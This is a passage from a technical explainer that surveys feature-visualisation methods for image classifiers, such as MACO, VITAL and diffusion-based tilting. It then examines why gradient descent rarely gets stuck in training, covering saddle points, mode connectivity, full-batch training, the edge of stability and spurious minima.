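A linear unit shows how the unit and the photographs each contribute to the picture. Apart from a constant, its activation is

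a = Σ_f r_f |g_f| cos(φ_f − θ_f),

where |g_f| and θ_f are the magnitude and phase of the unit's weights at frequency f. The best image has φ_f = θ_f for every wave. The unit decides where each wave goes, and the photographs decide how strong it is. Even a unit that responds almost entirely to fine stripes gets an image with a photograph's usual mixture of coarse and fine waves.

MACO takes 256 steps and uses only random crops and added noise. Six other classifiers recognised between 82 and 97 per cent of the images it made for a version of ResNet-50, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues also ran a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' covered-photograph test with 174 people, using class outputs instead of channels. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw images from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not do significantly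 better than people who saw no images.

MACO can't produce images whose spectrum differs from that of photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that such images may be needed to reveal some of what a network has learned, including features it shouldn't rely on.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

With the restrictions so far, the objective still includes the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces it with a comparison to real photographs. For a class output, the method records the activations of each channel in a few layers for random photographs of the class. It then changes the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution.

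The comparison works by sorting. Suppose a channel has activations of (5, 1, 3) at three positions in the synthetic image and (2, 8, 4) in a photograph. The program gives the photograph's largest value to the position where the synthetic image is highest, and so on down the list, so the targets are (8, 2, 4). The loss is the mean squared difference,

((5 − 8)² + (1 − 2)² + (3 − 4)²)/3 ≈ 3.67.

The score depends on how many positions have high or low values, not on the photograph's layout. An image covered in eyes therefore scores badly if the photographs each contain only two, whereas activation maximisation may reward every extra eye.

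For hidden units, the program uses the image patches that activate the unit most. It multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the target unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that responds to beaks might include grass, because beaks and grass often appear together.

Görgün and colleagues used four methods to generate images for ResNet-50's classes. DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximises the class score while also matching the statistics of activations from real images. The table gives the images' FID and how often ResNet-50 and CLIP assigned them to the intended class.

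| Method | ResNet-50 | CLIP | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |

VITAL came close to CLIP's accuracy on real photographs, which was 69.1 per cent. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images higher than the alternatives, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class names. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce an image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, but it takes two to three minutes to visualise a hidden unit.

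MACO's low score on ResNet-50 is hard to reconcile with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues report. The two papers used different versions of the network and different settings, and each relied on its own runs of the competing methods, so the size of the gap between methods is uncertain.

It is also unclear what VITAL's class images explain, because the basic loss doesn't include the class output. If a network recognised bananas only by their yellow colour, its earlier layers might still respond to their shape, and matching those layers could produce a realistic banana. The relevance scores are meant to prevent this, but they are optional for class outputs.

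### From climbing to sampling

All these methods look for a single best image, which may be very unusual. A sampler instead draws images in proportion to their probability. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues obtain an approximate sampler by adding noise to gradient ascent:

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log P_c(x) + ε₃ξ.

The first gradient makes the image more like photographs in general, the second makes it more like class c, and ξ is fresh noise at every step. The formula comes from Langevin dynamics, in which the gradient of the log probability has weight σ²/2 and the noise has standard deviation σ.

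The noise makes a large difference. For the earlier bell-curve distribution, whose peak is a uniform grey square, the Langevin update with σ² = 0.1 is

x ← 0.95x + 0.316ξ.

The noise keeps the image from fading to grey, so it settles at a typical distance of about 393 from grey, compared with 388 for true samples. Smaller steps would reduce the difference, and so would a test that rejects some steps. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues leave this test out.

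In this framework, plain activation maximisation has (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0), with no prior and no noise. A penalty on the squared norm corresponds to (λ, 1, 0), with a bell-curve prior. The objective can also be log P_c, which Nguyen, Clune and colleagues report works well. *Feature Visualization* suggests that a strong generative prior removes the problems with maximising class probabilities, perhaps because lowering the scores of rival classes does less harm when the image has to stay realistic.

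To estimate ∇log p, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues trained a network R to remove noise of standard deviation σ from images. The gradient is approximately (R(x) − x)/σ², the change R makes to an image x divided by σ². This worked poorly on pixels, so they searched over a generator's codes instead. Their earlier generator search tended to produce the same composition from different random starts, such as repeated close-ups of a thistle-like flower for "cardoon". The new version produced much more varied pictures.

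The method's best version used almost no noise, with settings of 10⁻⁵ for the prior, 1 for the gradient and 10⁻¹⁷ for the noise. A true Langevin step with a gradient weight of 1 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. More noise often made the images worse. In practice, the method is much closer to gradient ascent with a learned prior than to sampling.

### Tilting the distribution of photographs

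*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from the sampling problem. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. The paper looks for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. The solution is

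q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β is set by the chosen level. A short calculation shows why. For any q,

KL(q‖p) − β E_q[s] = KL(q‖q_β) − log Z,

and the right-hand side is smallest when q = q_β.

For example, let p be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let s(x) = x. Tilting moves the curve's centre to β without changing its shape, whereas gradient ascent on s would increase x forever. A search for the strongest photographs is like keeping only samples with x above 2. Those samples have an average activation of 2.37 and a divergence from p of 3.78, while the tilted curve with the same average has a divergence of 2.82.

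The paper makes two criticisms of activation maximisation. First, maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of the distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), and that peak need not be typical of the distribution. Second, the regulariser acts as a crude prior, exp(−λR(x)), which doesn't match real photographs. A total variation regulariser, for instance, may make the result too smooth regardless of what the feature responds to.

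To sample from q_β, the program uses a diffusion model as the prior. The model turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step it predicts the finished image x̂₀, and the program adds a multiple of β∇s(x̂₀), the gradient of the activation scaled by β, to the model's usual update.

The paper tests this on features from DINOv3, a large vision model, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It compares its method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate activating images. For 100 random features, the average activations were similar, at 16.2 for the new method, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, the scores were 0.58, 0.42 and 0.33, in the same order. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from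 1 to 4, and the average ratings were 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95.

These results support the claim that the images are clearer at a similar activation, but they come from a small pilot study, and a clear image may still show the wrong concept. The method is also slower and needs more memory than gradient ascent, because it runs a diffusion model for many steps.

The paper acknowledges that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. For example, even if a feature responds to a one-pixel checkerboard, the diffusion model will rarely generate one unless β is large enough to override the prior.

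## Why does the same greedy search seldom get stuck when it trains a large network?

Training by gradient descent is also a local search, yet large networks routinely reach a training loss close to zero from a single random start. Going by the two-peak landscape, we might expect most runs to end in a poor local minimum, since the loss over the weights can have many local minima. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, note that even in simple networks the number of local optima and saddle points can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

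Many of the local minima are harmless copies of each other. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 100 units therefore gives each solution 100! (a 158-digit number) versions with the same loss. Only the spurious minima, whose loss is higher than the lowest possible loss, matter here. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training seldom ends in one, and more than one reason could be right.

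### Saddle points

A tiny network with one input, one hidden unit and no ReLU computes w₁w₂x. If its only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The gradient and the loss are both zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The only other point with a zero gradient is (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5. That point is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights rise together from zero and rises if one weight rises while the other falls. So this landscape has no spurious minimum, even though it isn't a bowl.

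The Hessian (the table of all second derivatives) describes how the loss curves around a point with zero gradient. It gives one curvature, or eigenvalue, for each of N perpendicular directions, where N is the number of weights. The point is a minimum if all N curvatures are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. If each curvature were equally likely to have either sign, independently of the others, the chance of a minimum would be 2⁻ᴺ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten weights and 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

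Real curvatures aren't independent like coin tosses, but physicists have found a similar pattern in random functions of many variables. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work. In these functions, the share of downward directions at a zero-gradient point rises with the error. Such points are almost certain to be saddles when their error is far above the global minimum, and nearly all local minima have an error close to it.

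Dauphin and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow the same pattern. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, so that they could compute the curvatures exactly. They then used Newton's method to find points with zero gradient, since it moves towards such points whether they are minima or saddles. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting near weights from actual training runs and half from random weights. The points lay close to a curve on which the number of downward directions rises with the error, as the theory predicts. Many of the curvatures were close to zero, so the saddles sat on plateaus.

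This is the main direct evidence for the saddle-point explanation, and it comes from very small networks. Newton's method also finds only some of the zero-gradient points, so the searches may have missed others that don't fit the curve.

A saddle can also delay a search for a long time. Near one, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance v from the saddle, along a direction of curvature λ, by 1 − ηλ. The search therefore moves away from the saddle along directions where λ is negative. With η = 0.1, v takes 73 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1 if λ = −1, and about 6,900 if λ = −0.01. Garipov and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from a random start almost surely ends at a local minimum instead of a saddle point, but this result doesn't limit how long the escape takes.

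Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points are one reason training is hard. They proposed dividing the gradient in each direction by |λ|, a form of preconditioning that speeds up movement along gentle slopes. On an autoencoder with seven hidden layers, SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When they switched to an approximate version of their method, the error fell to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. Lower error was therefore still reachable when SGD stalled, though someone who had run only SGD could have mistaken the stall for a local minimum.

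The number of dimensions can't by itself explain why training and input optimisation turn out so differently. A CaffeNet image has far more pixel values than many of these small networks have weights, so a similar argument might apply to ascent on an image.

### More weights than the data can pin down

In the tiny network, one training example places one condition, w₁w₂ = 1, on two weights. The solutions therefore form curves, and the search can end anywhere along them.

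By the same count, a network with D weights and q outputs must satisfy qN equations in D unknowns to fit N training examples exactly. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that if D is larger than qN, the zero-loss solutions typically form a surface with D − qN dimensions. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which gives 500,000 equations. A network with a million weights would therefore have a solution surface of at least half a million dimensions, if it can fit the data at all. No solution on such a surface is an isolated point, although local minima with a higher loss might still exist.

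Garipov and colleagues found such connected solutions in experiments. They trained pairs of networks from different random weights, ŵ₁ and ŵ₂, and looked for a path between them with one bend, θ. The ends of the path stay fixed. At each step, the program picks a random point on the path, computes the loss of the network with those weights, and moves θ to lower that loss. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting paths. On the straight line between the same two networks, the test error of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 rose to 90 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

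Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found the same thing in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks between the two ends and moved each one downhill at right angles to the chain, adding more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10, where an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3.

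| Network | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Rise in test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.2 |

The highest loss on the DenseNet path is about five times the loss at its ends, but only about 1/900 of the loss of an untrained network. Barriers were higher on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The loss for ResNet-56 on that dataset rose from 0.04 to 0.30, compared with 4.6 for an untrained network. In general, wider and especially deeper networks had lower barriers. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) uses a different method to estimate barriers and also reports that they are lower for large networks than for small ones.

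Spare units may explain the trend. Suppose a network with two hidden units needs both of them to solve a task. Swapping the two units' weights gives an equally good network, but Draxler and colleagues give an example in which every path between the two versions passes through networks that give wrong answers. A third unit removes this barrier. Its input weights are first set to match the second unit's, and the second unit's output weight is gradually transferred to it. The second unit then no longer affects the network's output, so its input weights can change freely until they match the first unit's. Repeating these steps can complete the swap without changing the network's output at any point.

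Later work has mostly extended these findings. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many separately trained networks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) criticises the early path-finding methods as unreliable and presents one that works on a wider range of network designs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies this method to networks that add numbers modulo 97, and finds paths on which accuracy never falls below 99.85 per cent. It also notes that the method has connected transformers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) studies generative and contrastive models. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) attributes some of the connections to weight changes that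 do not affect the loss, such as raising w₁ and lowering w₂ in proportion.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes from such paths that calling the trained solutions local optima is a misnomer. That seems fair for the solutions training finds. But all these experiments begin with successful networks, so they can't show that the rest of the landscape has no spurious minima. Low barriers between good solutions also don't explain how a search from random weights reaches any of them.

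*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) summarises proofs that, under certain assumptions, every local minimum of an over-parameterised network's loss is global and gradient descent reaches zero loss. In an extremely wide network, each weight has to change only slightly to fit the data. The outputs therefore depend almost linearly on the weights throughout training, which makes a squared loss roughly bowl-shaped. Ordinary networks don't fit this description well, because the curvature of their loss can change by a factor of several hundred during training.

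### Does minibatch noise free the search?

Minibatch gradients differ from the full gradient, and this noise can push a search off a saddle. For example, the full gradient of the loss x² − y² has no y component at (1, 0), so gradient descent from that point converges to the saddle at (0, 0). If noise changes y by 0.001, each later step with learning rate η = 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2, and y reaches 1 after 38 steps.

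A random start makes it very unlikely that y is exactly zero, so noise isn't strictly necessary to leave a saddle. But it can make the escape much faster, according to theoretical work that Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) review in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. To test whether training could do without the noise, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing each gradient from all 50,000 training images, and compared its validation accuracy with that of SGD.

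| Training method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, with a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run made as many passes through the data as SGD but took only 300 steps, so its low accuracy doesn't show that it was stuck. Limiting the gradient's length to 0.25 kept the larger steps from destabilising the search. With this limit, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its error on new images was about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for SGD.

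The gradient penalty closed the remaining gap. Theorists had calculated that SGD with finite steps behaves roughly as if its loss included the extra term

(η/4) × (average of ‖∇L_B‖² over all batches B),

where L_B is the loss on batch B. This term favours weights at which every batch, taken separately, has a small gradient. Geiping and colleagues divided the training images into fixed blocks and added the penalty explicitly.

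These runs still used random flips and crops of the images. Geiping and colleagues also tried replacing the flips and crops with ten fixed copies of each image, so that nothing in training was random after the start. Accuracy was 95.11 per cent, compared with 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same copies. Adding random noise alone to the full gradient in the original 300-step setup gave at most 79 per cent.

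Noise therefore isn't necessary for reaching low training loss or high accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10. SGD still needs far less computation, since the full-batch runs made ten times as many passes through the data. Geiping and colleagues add that these landscapes do contain poor local minima, which specialised methods can find but gradient methods with standard starting weights don't.

### Steps that raise the loss

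Full-batch gradient descent is less greedy than it looks, even without noise. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, during training. For a bowl with sharpness S, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, each step crosses the bottom and lands further from it than the last. This is the same limit as the 2/L bound on step size.

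Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, the stability limit, and then stays at or slightly above it. From then on, the loss rises and falls from step to step but decreases over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability and observed it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer. When they reduced the step size partway through training, the sharpness began to rise again towards the new, higher limit.

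Smaller steps can avoid the edge, but they make training very slow. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues simulated training a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay within the limit throughout, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of η = 0.16.

The loss ½sx², with weights s and x, shows why the search doesn't diverge when the curvature exceeds the stability limit, 2/η. The curvature in the x direction is s. Suppose η is 0.1, so the limit is 20, and the search starts at x = 0.1 and s = 21. Each step at first multiplies x by about −1.1, so x alternates in sign and grows in size. But the derivative with respect to s is ½x², so each step also lowers s by ½ηx². This decrease is tiny at first, but reaches about 0.1 per step once the size of x reaches about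 1.4. After s drops below 20, the swings in x shrink, and the search settles at x = 0 with s near 19. The loss rises from about 0.1 to about 22 before it falls to 0.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on a general version of this argument. Suppose the weights swing around an average position w̄ along the sharpest direction, u. At w̄ + xu, the gradient is approximately

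∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign with x, so it averages out over the swings. The last term never changes sign, because x² is never negative, so every swing pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Averaging over time gives a smooth path that they call the central flow. When only one direction is unstable, it follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². They choose σ² so that the push towards lower sharpness exactly cancels the tendency to rise, which keeps S at 2/η. The result is a downhill path that never crosses the limit.

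The loss always falls along the central flow. The actual loss is roughly the loss on that path plus a contribution from the swings around it, so training can make progress while the measured loss rises. In tests on several kinds of network, the central flow closely predicted the averaged course of training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues don't explain why the sharpness rises, and their derivation is informal.

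Two papers refine this account. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a setting, with a loss of the form g + εh, in which the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent as ε shrinks towards zero. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the swings, so that this size lags behind the sharpness. It reproduces the sharpness overshooting 2/η and then oscillating, which the central flow leaves out. Its oscillations still differ somewhat from the real ones.

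All of this concerns full-batch training. Under SGD, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a particular value, though Cohen, Kaur and colleagues note that large steps and small batches both lead training to less sharp regions.

The edge of stability could help a search avoid some bad minima, because gradient descent can't settle in a minimum sharper than 2/η, but it wouldn't help with wide ones. The VGG experiment also suggests that training can succeed without this effect. The simulation with infinitely small steps always went downhill, as a purely greedy search does, and still reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training images. So for that network, breaking the greedy rule made training about 50 times faster but wasn't needed to avoid getting stuck.

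### When training does get stuck

Spurious minima do trap gradient descent in some networks. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" of the same form,

f(x) = Σ_i ReLU(w_i·x).

The teacher has k units, whose weight vectors are orthogonal, and the student has n units. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the average squared error over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't be why the search gets stuck. If n is at least k, the student can copy the teacher exactly and reach zero loss.

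Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist when n = k, for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with a loss clearly above zero, then used a computer to verify that a true local minimum lay very close by. They also ran 1,000 searches from random weights for each combination of sizes up to 20. With n = k, the chance of ending in a spurious minimum was high and rose with network size. The chance was much lower with one extra unit, and no search ended in a spurious minimum with two or more.

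This result supports the over-parameterisation account but limits the benefit to spare units, because making a network larger doesn't help if the task grows by the same amount. It also counts against the number of dimensions alone as an explanation, since the larger students had more weights but got stuck more often.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes the minima in networks of this type exactly. It shows that the spurious minima also attract SGD when it uses each example only once, so minibatch noise doesn't reliably keep the search from getting stuck. Extra units make the global minima easier to reach, and fewer runs end in spurious ones. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* reports that some problems of practical interest do have poor local minima.

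Plateaus are a more common problem. If the tiny network starts with w₁ = w₂ = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 in the first 48 steps, but it is below 0.02 by step 80. The search spends most of its steps leaving the saddle at the origin, so someone who stopped it after 40 steps would think it had failed.

Larger networks can have similar plateaus when several hidden units compute almost the same thing. Dauphin and colleagues describe earlier work on student networks in which the loss hardly moved until the units began to specialise. If two units start with the same weights, they receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical, which is one reason training starts from random weights.

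In grokking, the training loss falls early, but accuracy on new data stays poor for a long time and then rises suddenly. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* studies a network that behaves this way on modular addition. The search succeeds at lowering the training loss long before the network learns to add numbers outside its training data.

Step sizes matter as well. When Geiping and colleagues trained VGG-16 with full batches and the usual settings for SGD, its accuracy averaged 47 per cent and varied widely between runs. With their adjusted settings, it reached about 94 per cent. They point out that standard training routines came from an enormous amount of experimentation with small batches. People have also tended to keep the network designs that train well, so the success of training partly reflects decades of selection. Training with a randomly chosen design, starting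 weights and step size would probably get stuck much more often.

### Any good network, or a particular picture

Input optimisation also seldom gets badly stuck, judged by the value of its objective. Ordinary ascent on a ResNet-18 reached average logits of about 300, and Mądry and colleagues' restarts from 100,000 random points ended at similar losses. The reason may be that there are so many solutions. Requiring one logit to equal 300 places a single condition on the 150,528 numbers in an image, so if any such image exists, there is normally a 150,527-dimensional surface of them. This makes a high value easy to reach, but it also makes the value alone unlikely to single out a recognisable picture.

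Training benefits from having many solutions because any of them is usually acceptable. Draxler and colleagues' networks had similar test errors but made different mistakes. For the ResNets and DenseNets, at most 70 per cent of the images that one network misclassified were also misclassified by another. Someone who wants to classify photographs can use either network or combine them. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of networks from different parts of a path reduced the error.

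It still matters somewhat which solution training finds. Two of Geiping and colleagues' methods reached about the same training loss, but one made 50% more errors on new images. They could measure that difference on the validation images and change the method until the difference disappeared. There is no comparable test for two optimised images that both reach a logit of 300, even if one shows a banana and the other looks like static. A person has to choose between them by eye, or add a regulariser beforehand that steers the search towards one kind of image.
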